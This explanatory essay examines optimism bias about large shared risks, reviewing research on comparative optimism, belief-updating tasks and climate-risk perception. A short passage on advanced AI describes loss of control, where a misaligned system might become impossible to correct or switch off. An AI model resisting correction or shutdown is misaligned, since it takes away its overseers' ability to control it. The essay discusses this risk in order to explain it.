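# Optimism Bias and Large Shared Risks: The Evidence from Climate Change and Its Lessons for AI Risk

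## What does it mean to be too optimistic about a shared risk?

When someone says "it will all turn out well" about climate change, she may mean any of four things. She may think the harm will be mild. She may think it will be serious but will fall on people who live elsewhere or after her time. She may expect governments, companies and other citizens to do enough to prevent it. Or she may expect technology to fix it, for example with very cheap clean power or machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

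Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Three degrees of warming could do terrible damage to others and still leave a well-off person in a cool country fairly comfortable. Governments could cut emissions sharply with equipment that factories already sell, without any new invention. A working technology could also arrive too late to help much. Health Policy Watch, covering a United Nations report of September 2026, relayed a warning that cooling the planet back to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels would not restore the world as it was before warming passed that level. The four also require different evidence, since physics and ecology bear on how bad the damage gets but not on whether parliaments will pass laws. So we can't judge whether the speaker is too optimistic until she says which of the four she means.

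Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, where it traps heat. The planet has warmed by about 1.4°C so far, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates future warming every year. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the 2026 estimates as 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if countries carry out their climate pledges and keep up similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Even half a degree makes a difference to coral reefs. Dawn, reporting on the previous year's edition, put reef losses at 70% or more with 1.5°C of warming and at 99% with 2°C. The 2026 UNEP report also describes progress since the Paris climate agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot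 is not surrender'* (2026). Renewable energy has boomed, coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than forecasters projected, and climate policies have cut emissions in many places.

### Optimism bias and its neighbours

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to judge good outcomes more likely, or bad ones less likely, than the evidence warrants. The philosophy paper *Optimism, Agency, and Success* gives the example of a driver who underestimates her chances of ever being in a car accident. Someone who overestimates her chances of winning the lottery makes the same mistake about a good outcome.

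Comparative optimism is the habit of rating one's own risk as lower than other people's. Newlyweds who think their marriage is safer than the average marriage are comparatively optimistic. As Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017) point out in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, someone can be comparatively optimistic and still overestimate their own risk. For example, a woman may think her chance of breast cancer is smaller than most women's but still put it higher than a medical risk calculator would. The belief that climate harm will fall on others is also comparative, so a person can hold it while expecting the total harm to be enormous.

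Wishful thinking means believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true, as when a football fan is sure every week that his team will win. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, tested for this in 900 people before the 2016 US presidential election. They asked each person whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, showed them evidence, and asked again. People changed their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not that evidence agreed with their earlier expectations. Optimism bias can also have causes other than wishful thinking. Someone who has read only cheerful articles about the climate may be far too optimistic even if her wishes haven't affected her judgement.

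Collective optimism is the expectation of a good outcome for a country or for humanity, rather than for oneself. A shopkeeper who is confident that the national economy will recover, whether or not his shop survives, is a collective optimist. People often have personal optimism without the collective kind. In *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) review studies from the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey in which people expected mostly pleasant events in their own lives and mostly unpleasant ones for their nation. In their own experiments, run in China in 2020, they randomly assigned 226 students and 220 other adults to imagine either personal or national events, from a week to 15 years ahead, and to rate how positive each event was. Participants rated both kinds of events as positive, with no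 significant difference between them, so pessimism about the nation is common but not universal. In a British sample, *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* reports only a weak relation between the two outlooks, so showing that people are optimistic about the climate requires separate evidence from their optimism about their own health.

Techno-optimism, roughly, is the belief that technology will largely or wholly solve a problem. A smoker who counts on a cure for lung cancer by the time he needs one is a techno-optimist in this sense. Definitions vary, which matters when comparing studies. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) defines techno-optimism as the view that technological progress will soon bring large emissions cuts. Lamb and colleagues count it among twelve arguments that accept climate change but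 justify doing little about it, though they grant that such faith "may be warranted in some cases". They object to the unsupported claims added to it, such as that electric planes are nearly here or that fast growth in renewables makes strict policy unnecessary. MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* defines it more broadly, as the belief that technological change automatically leads to better outcomes for society. It also reports an objection from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who think this belief overlooks the economic and political decisions that people make alongside the technology.

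Optimism as a personality trait, which psychologists call dispositional optimism, is a general tendency to expect things to go well, rather than an expectation about something in particular. Researchers measure it with questionnaires such as the revised Life Orientation Test. *Neurostructural correlates of optimism*, a brain-imaging study that used the test, quotes one of its six statements: "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." People rate their agreement from 1 to 5. A high score is not an error, because the test includes no predictions about specific events that could turn out wrong. A cheerful temperament also does not determine what someone thinks about a given danger. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* notes that the same people can be unrealistically optimistic about some situations and pessimistic about others.

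### When does hope become bias?

A hopeful belief is not necessarily biased, and a hopeful remark may not express a belief at all. Jefferson and colleagues imagine a woman, Mary, who says that she won't get divorced. She may believe this, or she may only hope so, in which case she thinks it is possible and good, and poor odds don't show that she is mistaken. "It will all turn out well" can also express a hope, or be a way of comforting a child. How people act helps to show whether they believe what they say. For example, people who go without health insurance because they assume that they will stay healthy are acting on a belief.

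Calling a belief too optimistic requires a benchmark, and the obvious one is the actual outcome. A student who expects to finish in the top tenth of her class will find out whether she was right. Outcomes work less well as a benchmark for beliefs about chances. In another example from Jefferson and colleagues, Liam thinks that a fair die has a one in two chance of landing on six. He is still wrong about the odds if he throws a six, and it would take many throws to reveal his mistake.

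Another benchmark is the base rate, or how often an event happens in the relevant population. Insurers know roughly how many drivers crash in a year, so a researcher can compare drivers' expectations with the actual crash rate for the group. But any one driver may be safer than the rest and know it. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a critical study of the comparative method, stresses that a comparison designed for groups supports no conclusion about a single participant. Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), therefore distinguish four types of unrealistic optimism by whether it is absolute or comparative and whether it is measured in individuals or groups.

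The remaining standard is the person's own evidence. In an example from Jefferson and colleagues, an actuarial calculation gives Timothy a 60% risk of a heart attack, he puts it at 30%, and he never has one. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the calculation left something out or he was lucky. But if what he knew about his risk factors gave him no good reason to say 30%, he was too optimistic, regardless of the outcome. *Rational Optimism* (2024) applies the same standard, which philosophers call epistemic rationality, or believing what one's evidence strongly supports. A forecast can meet this standard and still turn out false.

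The evidence is the only benchmark for optimism about the climate of 2100, because the outcome is more than seventy years away and Earth has had only one industrial civilisation, which leaves no similar cases to count. Anyone who claims that people are too optimistic about climate change therefore has to show what evidence those people have and why it does not support their confidence.

Judging whether someone is too optimistic takes more than quoting a temperature, because UNEP's figures are conditional. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming if current policies continue. A person who expects 2.2°C may know this and think policies will change. Her belief is then about politics, and we should check it against what governments are doing. According to the Mail & Guardian, their latest pledges, fully carried out, would cut 2035 emissions to 11–15% below the 2025 level. UNEP's most ambitious pathway needs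 a 45% cut by then. She would need a reason to expect governments to exceed their pledges, though she might have one.

Someone who expects warming to be back at 1.5°C by 2100 is also relying on technology. Besides deep emissions cuts, the return would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently, which is roughly eight years of emissions at 2024 levels. UNEP considers it uncertain whether this can be done at that scale, and even its most ambitious pathway has only about a 50% chance of getting back to 1.5°C. It is reasonable to hope for that outcome, but the evidence doesn't justify confidence in it. There is very little basis for still expecting warming never to pass 1.5°C, since UNEP now regards that chance as lost.

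People can judge the most likely outcome correctly and still be too optimistic about a risk. A homeowner is right to say her house probably won't burn down, but she buys insurance anyway. Likewise, "it will probably turn out well" can be a fair reading of the evidence but a poor reason to relax if the less likely outcome is bad enough.

### What makes a risk shared and slow

Divorce and heart attacks, the usual examples in this research, affect one person or household at a time. Climate change is different partly because its harm accumulates. UNEP estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels add up to about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. No single year looks decisive, but each adds to a total that cutting emissions later does not reduce unless someone also removes the carbon.

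Cause and effect are also far apart in time. Even on UNEP's most ambitious pathway, in which emissions fall 18% by 2030, temperatures keep rising until about mid-century. This delay may prolong mistaken beliefs. Jefferson and colleagues cite research in which people became less optimistic just before learning a result, and were less optimistic about misfortunes they had already experienced. Those findings concern personal events, but if they also apply to shared risks, people have few occasions to correct their optimism about a danger whose worst effects arrive decades later.

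A country that reduces a shared risk bears the full cost of doing so but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose there are a hundred equal countries, and a measure costs the country adopting it 1 unit and spares the world 10 units of harm, spread evenly. A country that acts alone spends 1 unit and gets back 0.1, but if all hundred act, each gets back 10 for the same cost. More generally, with N countries, a cost c and a total benefit b from each country's measure, a country gains by acting alone only if b/N is greater than c, while all gain by acting together whenever b is greater than c. This is the free-rider problem, which Lamb and colleagues see behind several arguments for delay, such as the British politician Nigel Farage's complaint about closing smelters in a country that produces 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide.

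Real countries are much less equal than the ones in the example. The G20 group of large economies produces three-quarters of global emissions, as NDTV reports, while small island states face flooding that could make some of their land uninhabitable. People not yet born have no say. Free riding can also make the belief that others will act false. One person can hold that belief without doing harm, but if everyone holds it and waits, no one acts.

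The other shared risk is advanced artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The two main worries are misuse and loss of human control. Somebody could misuse a capable system to shut down a power grid or design a pathogen. Loss of control is a problem of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a system is not aligned and is capable enough, people may be unable to correct it or switch it off. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and here too there is no set of similar cases from which to take a base rate.

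"It will all turn out well" has the same range of meanings when people say it about AI. They may mean that the systems will prove less dangerous than the pessimists think, that the damage will fall on other people, that companies and governments will take the necessary care, or that engineers will solve alignment in time. The incentives resemble those for emissions, since a developer that slows down bears the loss itself while everyone shares the added safety. The timing may differ, because AI systems change within months and a serious loss of control could come suddenly instead of building up over decades.

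## How is optimism bias measured, and do the findings hold up?

The best-known evidence for optimism bias comes from questions about people's own lives, such as how likely they are to get cancer or own a home. Psychologists have mostly either asked people to compare their own chances with other people's, or shown them a statistic and measured how far they change their estimates. Both methods can make a group look optimistic even when nobody in it has made a mistake, and psychologists still disagree about how much of the evidence this explains.

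### Comparing yourself with your classmates

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. Some events were pleasant, such as owning a home or living past 80, and others were unpleasant, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher for the pleasant events and lower for the unpleasant ones. These answers can't all be accurate, because students can't, on average, have better chances than their classmates.

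Weinstein found that how optimistic the students were about an event depended on how desirable it was, how likely it seemed, whether they had experienced it, how much control they thought they had over it, and whether they had a clear picture of the typical victim. For instance, a student who pictures heart attack victims as overweight smokers can easily conclude that she is safer than average.

People may also give such answers without any wishful thinking. A student comparing her chances with her classmates' may think only about her own. If she expects to own a home one day, she says her chances are above average, even though most of her classmates expect to own one too. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* reports two studies that fit this explanation. Participants were too optimistic about common good events and rare bad ones, but too pessimistic about rare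 good events and common bad ones, whereas wishful thinking would have made them optimistic about all four.

Harris and Hahn's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), which reuses Weinstein's title, raises a more basic objection. They argue that a group can look optimistic for statistical reasons even if every answer is unbiased. Suppose that a disease strikes 5 people in 100 and that all 100 know whether they will get it. A researcher asks them to rate their risk from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above average). The 95 who will stay healthy have a risk of zero, which is only slightly below the average of 5%, so they answer −1. The 5 who will fall ill answer +3. The mean is (95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8, so the group looks optimistic even though every answer is accurate.

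The ratings don't cancel out because the scale is too short. In percentage points the differences cancel out, since 95 people are 5 points below the average and 5 people are 95 points above it. For the ratings to cancel out too, the 5 people above the average would have to answer +19, but the scale stops at +3. Real people don't know whether they will get the disease, but they do know whether they smoke or have a family history of it. For a rare disease, that information is often enough to put most people a little below the average risk and a few people far above it.

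Rare events also cause a sampling problem. If an event strikes one person in 1,000, there is about a 77% chance that a sample of 258 people includes nobody who will suffer it. Everyone in such a sample could correctly say that their risk is below average.

The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about bad outcomes that are common. If the disease strikes 95 people in 100, most people are slightly above the average risk and say so. The egocentrism studies found this pattern too, so we can't tell from it whether people forgot about others or answered correctly on an awkward scale. The problem also affects surveys about climate damage. If only a few houses in a town stand on the flood plain, most households can truthfully rate their flood risk as below average.

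### The updating task

*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) tested for optimistic updating, which means revising a belief further after good news than after equally surprising bad news. This test did not use ratings against an average. According to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*, 19 participants aged 19 to 27 considered 80 unpleasant events, such as diseases.

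In the task, a participant reads the name of an event and estimates the chance that it will happen to her. She then sees how often it happens to people like her. After doing this for every event, she estimates each chance again. The researchers count a statistic as good news if it is lower than her first estimate, because the event is less likely than she thought, and as bad news if it is higher. Her score for each event is the number of percentage points her estimate moved towards the statistic.

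Suppose Anna puts her risk of a disease at 40%, learns that the figure for people like her is 30%, and lowers her estimate to 31%. She has closed 9 points of a 10-point gap, or 90%. Ben puts his own risk at 10%, learns the same figure, and raises his estimate to 14%. He has closed 4 points of a 20-point gap, or 20%. If people generally react to good news as Anna did and to bad news as Ben did, their beliefs will stay optimistic no matter how many statistics they read.

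Because some statistics are more surprising than others, researchers also calculate how strongly each participant responds to surprise. They fit a line, update = b₀ + b₁ × gap, once for her good news and once for her bad news. The slope b₁ is roughly how much more she changes her estimate for each extra point of gap. Researchers also test whether participants remember the statistics, since someone who forgets bad news would get the same score as someone who remembers it but disregards it.

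Sharot and colleagues found that people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news. The effect appeared in 15 of the 19 participants (79%).

### Is optimistic updating a statistical artefact?

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, call the result a statistical artefact, meaning that the method can produce it even when people have no bias. The statistic describes a population and Ben is estimating his own risk, so he shouldn't move all the way to 30% if he has good reason to think he is safer than most people. How far he should move also depends on what he previously thought the population figure was, which the original scoring doesn't account for.

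We can calculate what Ben should have said using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose Ben thought the population figure was 20%, or odds of 1/4. His own 10% is odds of 1/9, so he thought his odds were 4/9 of the population's. The true population figure of 30% is odds of 3/7. If his reasons for thinking himself safer still hold, his new odds should be 3/7 × 4/9 = 4/21, a probability of 16%. He said 14%, which is 2 points off. If Anna considered herself typical, she should have moved to 30%, and she was 1 point off. Both reacted almost rationally, yet they score 90% and 20% on the task, and the difference is taken as optimism.

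The task's original scoring method can also misclassify good news as bad. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, describe someone who puts her own risk of robbery at 10% and the risk for people like her at 40%, and then learns that the second figure is really 30%. This is good news, and by Bayes' rule she should lower her own estimate to about 7%. If she does, the original method records a 3-point move in the wrong direction, because it counts the 30% as bad news for being higher than her 10%.

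To show that such effects could add up, Shah and colleagues simulated 52 people who followed Bayes' rule. Nearly all thought their own risk was lower than other people's, and as a group they showed optimistic updating. Shah and colleagues also applied several methods of analysis to five experiments with real people and found no evidence of optimism. But they think all the methods have serious weaknesses, so their results don't prove that people treat good and bad news alike. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision*, which also compared people with Bayes' rule, found that they mostly changed their minds too little. More of them leaned towards pessimism than optimism, and a sizeable share were close to rational.

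Garrett and Sharot had already tested whether mislabelled news explains the effect. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), they asked participants to estimate the population figure as well as their own risk, which showed which statistics were good news for each person. People still updated optimistically about themselves. They also seemed to update optimistically about the population figures, but their earlier beliefs could account for that, so even researchers who defend optimistic updating found it only in people's beliefs about themselves. This matters for climate change because a belief about a shared danger is more like an estimate of how many people will suffer something than an estimate of one's own risk.

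In 2017, Garrett and Sharot also compared 32 participants with Bayes' rule and found that the participants departed from it more after bad news than after good. They object that the imaginary people in the simulation were unrealistic because, on average, those people put their own odds at 0.70 times the usual ones. The average among Garrett and Sharot's participants was 1.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and an average of 1 would produce no false optimism.

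That last argument is weaker than it looks, because averages of ratios can mislead. Someone who puts their own odds at half the usual figure for one event and double the usual figure for another has an average ratio of 1.25, although the two judgements cancel out. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that a group can have an average ratio of 1 or more and still rate its own risks as lower than other people's, and that this happened in their data.

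Garrett and Sharot make a stronger point about the events that Shah and colleagues chose, most of which were uncommon. If an event happens to 20% of people and the scale runs from 0 to 100, someone can guess up to 80 points too high but only 20 points too low, so there is more room to revise down than up. Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who gave a random first estimate and then moved a random distance towards the statistic. With Shah and colleagues' events, these random guessers looked optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones in every simulated experiment. Shah and colleagues had found the same pattern in people and taken the pessimism as evidence against a general optimism bias. When Garrett and Sharot used events with frequencies centred on 50%, a bias appeared in only 5% of simulations, the rate expected by chance.

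They then ran a new study with 142 people and 54 everyday events, whose monthly frequencies they had measured in a separate survey. For unpleasant events, people moved 10.7 points on average after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events the figures were 8.7 and 7.8, a much smaller but still statistically significant difference. The balanced frequencies answer the objection about room on the scale. However, Garrett and Sharot did not ask people what they thought the population figures were, so the study can't show whether someone in Ben's position reacted rationally. They also left out 56 of the 200 people they recruited because questionnaire scores suggested possible depression. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* notes that researchers have linked depression with less optimistic but more accurate estimates of one's own performance, so leaving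 these people out may have raised the average.

Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested how people revise their estimates for events they neither want nor fear. If people revise their estimates more after learning that a neutral event is rarer than they thought than after learning that it is more common, hope can't be the reason. Burton and colleagues found such an asymmetry in three versions of the task, with 300 participants in total and an analysis plan registered beforehand. However, the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers could not explain.

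Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reply that Burton and colleagues again used mostly uncommon events, which makes downward moves larger. They also count a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 500 participants. When all four are combined, one method of analysis shows a clear asymmetry and three give p-values of 0.06 or 0.07. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Garrett and Sharot treat these three results as failures to find a bias, but results that narrowly miss the threshold are weak evidence that there is no bias.

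Garrett and Sharot also ran their own experiment, in which 100 people estimated the chances of things like buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Their main analysis found no asymmetry. Of the other methods they borrowed from Burton and colleagues, one gave a result consistent with Burton's finding and two showed a significant asymmetry in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore failed to reproduce the neutral-event bias, but it supports Burton and colleagues' complaint that the result depends on the method. Garrett and Sharot had not registered their plan in advance. Researchers on both sides also had a history with the task, since Sharot helped to create it and Harris, Shah and Hahn had criticised it before they worked on the 2022 experiments.

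The critics have established that a larger response to good news doesn't by itself show optimism. Researchers also need to know what people thought the population figure was, and to use events that leave estimates equal room to move up and down. Garrett and Sharot have established that some of the evidence against optimistic updating came from lopsided sets of events, and that mislabelled news doesn't account for the effect in their own data. Studies disagree on whether people give bad news less weight than Bayes' rule requires, so that question remains open. More simulations may not settle it. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* runs simulated agents with a built-in bias towards good outcomes through the task to see whether they behave like human participants. Even if they do, the simulation by Shah and colleagues shows that agents without such a bias can behave the same way.

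### The bias during the pandemic

If people do update optimistically, they may stop doing so in hard times. Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, gave the task to 123 people in France. They tested 58 outside the pandemic (in October 2019 or June 2022) and 65 during it (in the first lockdown or May 2021). Outside the pandemic, people updated their beliefs more after good news than after bad. This difference disappeared during the pandemic, mainly because people responded less to good news, and had returned by June 2022.

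The study avoids some of the earlier objections. Khalid and colleagues used events with frequencies from 10% to 70% and let people answer between 3% and 77%, so their estimates could move in both directions. They also asked each person to estimate someone else's risk, and the result held when they used that estimate to decide what counted as good news. When they retested 28 of the 2019 participants during the lockdown, those people's bias had shrunk as well.

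But the groups were small, and Khalid and colleagues put the study's statistical power at 75%, so a study of this size would miss a real effect of this strength about a quarter of the time. Participants tested during the pandemic were also older, about 42 on average compared with about 34 for the others. The analysis adjusted for age, but it couldn't adjust for where people took the test, because everyone in the pandemic groups took it online and everyone else took it in a laboratory. The 28 people who took it twice also switched from the laboratory to their computers at home, and by then they had seen the task before. The bias may have faded because of fear, or because people behave differently at home. Khalid and colleagues did not measure stress, so they can't say what about the pandemic would have caused the change.

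### Paying people to see bad news

Wishful thinking is hard to isolate with the updating task because researchers can't control what participants want or what they know about themselves. Nobody wants cancer, and a participant may know much more about her own health than the researchers do. The election study by Tappin and colleagues had a similar limit because voters had chosen their own candidates. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems by deciding which answer would be unwelcome and paying participants for correct answers.

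In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and reported whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial they learned which tilt was dangerous. If that tilt appeared, they had a one in three chance of getting an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could earn them money, so their best strategy was to report what they saw. People identified harmless patterns correctly 72.3% of the time and dangerous ones 68.6% of the time. A habit of answering "left" could not explain this difference, because the dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right.

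Three online experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money and varied what people had to judge. In these and the shock experiment, people were worse at recognising the pattern that threatened them.

| Threat | What people judged | Participants | Drop in accuracy for threatening patterns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Tilt of one pattern | 60 | 4.1 |
| Loss of money | Tilt of one pattern | 221 | 16.5 |
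| Loss of money | Overall tilt of eight patterns in a row | 426 | 4.3 |
| Loss of money | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 407 | 8.5 |

Across all 1,114 people, accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Random guessing gives 50%, so the threat reduced people's accuracy above chance by almost a third.

The objections to the earlier research don't apply here. Each pattern has a correct answer, and participants have no private knowledge that would justify a different one. Engelmann and colleagues also checked whether fear had made people careless, which would have made them less accurate overall than when no money was at stake. Instead, their accuracy with no money at stake fell between their accuracy on threatening and harmless patterns, as expected if they were leaning towards the harmless answer. Some people might have believed that their answers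 could prevent a loss, but the gap between threatening and harmless patterns was about as large among the 81% who correctly said afterwards what had determined the losses.

Clearer evidence reduced the bias. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for patterns with an obvious or moderate tilt and about 8 points for the hardest ones. In every experiment, people misread threatening patterns more often when they were harder to judge.

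Paying people more for accuracy had much less effect. Engelmann and colleagues raised the prize from €1 to €20 in the first experiment, from £0.10 to £8 in the second and from £0.05 to £10 in the third, and the gap did not shrink significantly in any of them. People had noticed the money, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder. In the second experiment, when the prize was £8, misreading a threatening pattern cost them about £0.87 on average, roughly what they could earn in ten minutes on the website where they had signed up. Engelmann and colleagues also cite research in which football fans stayed too confident in their team even when an accurate prediction could earn them up to $50.

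In Engelmann and colleagues' model, a person weighs the comfort of a hopeful belief against the consequences of being wrong, and the size of the bias is W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ). Here σ is how much dread troubles the person, q is the chance of the shock when the dangerous pattern appears, Z is how bad the shock would be, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. The model therefore predicts that the bias shrinks with a larger prize or clearer evidence and grows with a larger threat. When the researchers raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, people became more anxious, but their bias did not grow significantly. Only the prediction about clearer evidence held in every experiment, so people don't seem to calculate how much self-deception is worth the risk.

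In the dot experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to answer and could find the truth by counting. Higher pay reduced bias among the 38% who sometimes counted, but not among the just over half who never did. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias whatever the prize. So pay seems to work by getting people to gather better evidence, which makes it harder to settle on a comforting answer. This suggests that rewarding accurate forecasts will do little where forecasters have no way to learn more.

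Dread also appears to matter more than hope. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, half started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time, so both groups could expect to finish with about £8. Those facing losses were about 14 points worse at recognising the pattern that lost them money. Those hoping for gains were about 5 points better at recognising the pattern that paid nothing, which is slightly pessimistic. Engelmann and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered prizes, gave such mixed results.

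These experiments are the best evidence that people misread facts because the facts are unpleasant, but we can't infer from them how large the bias is elsewhere. The gap ranged from 4 to 17 points across similar tasks, and some participants had the opposite bias, seeing threats too often. The threats were also small and only seconds away, whereas the worst climate damage is decades away and far more serious. Participants also couldn't prevent the shock or the loss. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether people see a danger more clearly when they can pay to avert it, as they can with climate change.

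## Do people expect climate change to turn out well?

On the whole, people don't expect climate change to turn out well. Most people in recent surveys see it as a serious threat, and most Americans doubt that governments will do enough to prevent the worst of it. But people tend to think that others will suffer more than they will, which is easy to mistake for optimism about the climate.

### Do people think they are safer than others?

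*Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions* (Sandlund, Bergquist and Bjälkebring, 2026) pooled 60 datasets covering 70,337 people in 17 countries to compare how people rated their own climate risk with how they rated other people's. In 81 of 83 comparisons, people rated their own risk lower on average, both for climate change in general and for particular weather hazards.

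The average difference was d = −0.54, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. For example, if people rated other people's risk at 6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a d of −0.54 would mean they rated their own at about 4.9. Psychologists usually call a gap of this size medium. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.68 to −0.39, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

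The University of Gothenburg's summary of the research, *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others*, reports that 65% of participants rated their own risk as lower than other people's. A gap of d = 0.54 also implies a 65% chance that a randomly chosen rating of one's own risk is lower than a randomly chosen rating of someone else's, so the reported figure may have been calculated from d rather than by counting people.

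Sandlund and colleagues' data can't establish that the pattern is a misperception, although they call it one. Bergquist says in the university's summary that the studies did not measure anyone's actual risk, so he and his colleagues cannot tell whether individual assessments are too optimistic. Many may be correct. A well-insured office worker in Stockholm who thinks climate change threatens her less than it threatens humanity overall is almost certainly right. The gap was also wider in low-risk regions such as Europe than in high-risk regions such as Asia, and wider when people compared themselves with all of humanity than with their neighbours. We would expect both differences if people were judging their risks fairly well.

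Accurate judgement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People also rated their own risk well below that of their compatriots, which can't be right on average, even if a country such as Sweden is safer than most. Some of this difference could come from the problems with rating scales and sampling that Harris and Hahn identified. To find out how much bias remains, researchers would have to compare each person's answer with something like a flood map or heat forecast for their address.

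The two exceptions among the 83 comparisons came from farmers in China and South Korea whom climate change had already affected directly. Bjälkebring takes this as a sign that experience reduces the effect. But these are only two samples, and a farmer's income depends on the weather, so these farmers may have rated their risk higher because it was higher. Larger surveys do connect experience with concern. *Global Public Concerns about Climate Change* reports, from data on 121 countries, that people were more concerned if severe weather had harmed them or someone they knew. The University of Leeds' *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready* (2026) also found a strong link between bad experiences of weather and perceived risk. Neither finding shows that experience makes people judge their risk more accurately, because people who have lived through floods often live where floods are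 likely.

### Good and bad news about the climate

Someone who thinks she is safer than others may still accept bad news about the climate. Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How people update their beliefs about climate change* by adapting the updating task. Participants considered consequences of climate change, such as flooding, water shortages and species extinctions, instead of personal misfortunes, and revised their estimates after seeing scientific projections.

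Kube and colleagues designed their study to address some of the disputes over the original task. They chose projections that averaged a little over 50%, so estimates had about as much room to rise as to fall, and they divided each revision by the size of the gap between the estimate and the projection. They also registered in advance their prediction that people would respond more to good news.

The prediction failed twice. In 2020, 278 people responded slightly more to bad news than to good (d = 0.248). About 60% of them responded more to bad news and 35% to good. In 2021, 306 people showed no significant difference (d = 0.045), with 48% responding more to bad news and 46% to good.

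The 2021 experiment is the better test of beliefs about a shared danger. In 2020, participants estimated how likely they were to be affected themselves, but the projections they saw described events in general. A participant who lived somewhere sheltered might reasonably discount those projections. In 2021, Kube and colleagues asked about the events themselves, such as how much longer droughts in Germany would last with 3°C of warming. People have private information about their own health or house but hardly any about future droughts, so participants had little such reason to ignore the statistic, though some may still have distrusted the projections.

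Kube and colleagues think their results fit the idea that people are optimistic about their own lives but not about global problems. The 2020 question fits this idea less well, because it was about personal risk and so should have brought out the optimism. Alternatively, they suggest that participants may have found the subject threatening and so paid closer attention to warnings, or may have struggled to work out their own risk from projections about whole regions.

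The sample also limits how widely the results apply, since the participants were German, about 30 years old on average, and roughly 70% women. Nobody tested whether they remembered the projections. The main comparison used only eight scenarios per person in 2020 and ten in 2021, which makes individual scores unreliable. Even if no one had been biased, random variation would have made about half of the participants lean towards good news, so the 35–45% who did may not be the optimistically biased subgroup that Kube and colleagues describe.

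Some evidence suggests that the leaning isn't purely random. People who responded more to good news scored slightly higher on optimism as a personality trait, with a correlation of 0.13 in both experiments. They also had slightly weaker pro-environmental attitudes (−0.13 in 2020 and −0.18 in 2021). These relationships are very small. A correlation of 0.13 means that one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Responding more to good news was unrelated to people's intentions to help the environment in 2020 and had a weak negative correlation with them (−0.15) in 2021.

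How people respond to climate news may depend more on their existing views than on whether the news is good. Kube and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunstein and colleagues in which people who doubted climate change revised their beliefs more when told warming might be milder than expected. Those most convinced of the threat revised theirs more when told it might be worse. Wishful thinking does not easily explain why the convinced group responded more to bad news. Kube and colleagues object that the experiment tested only one belief and used invented projections.

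They also tested whether a video could reduce optimism bias. Halfway through the scenarios, they randomly assigned people to watch one of four things:

- a video about the dangers of climate change
- the same video, followed by one about what individuals can do
- a video about common errors in judging risk, including optimism bias
- something unrelated, which was a history of German pensions in 2020 and a scene from the film *Bend It Like Beckham* in 2021

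Watching a video about optimism bias did not change how people weighed good and bad news afterwards. This is a weak test of such videos, because the participants had no overall optimistic bias to correct. In 2020, the group that watched the bias video made more accurate first estimates in the later scenarios, but so did the group that watched a video about the history of pensions. In 2021, accuracy improved most among people who watched the video about dangers, significantly more than among those who watched the bias video.

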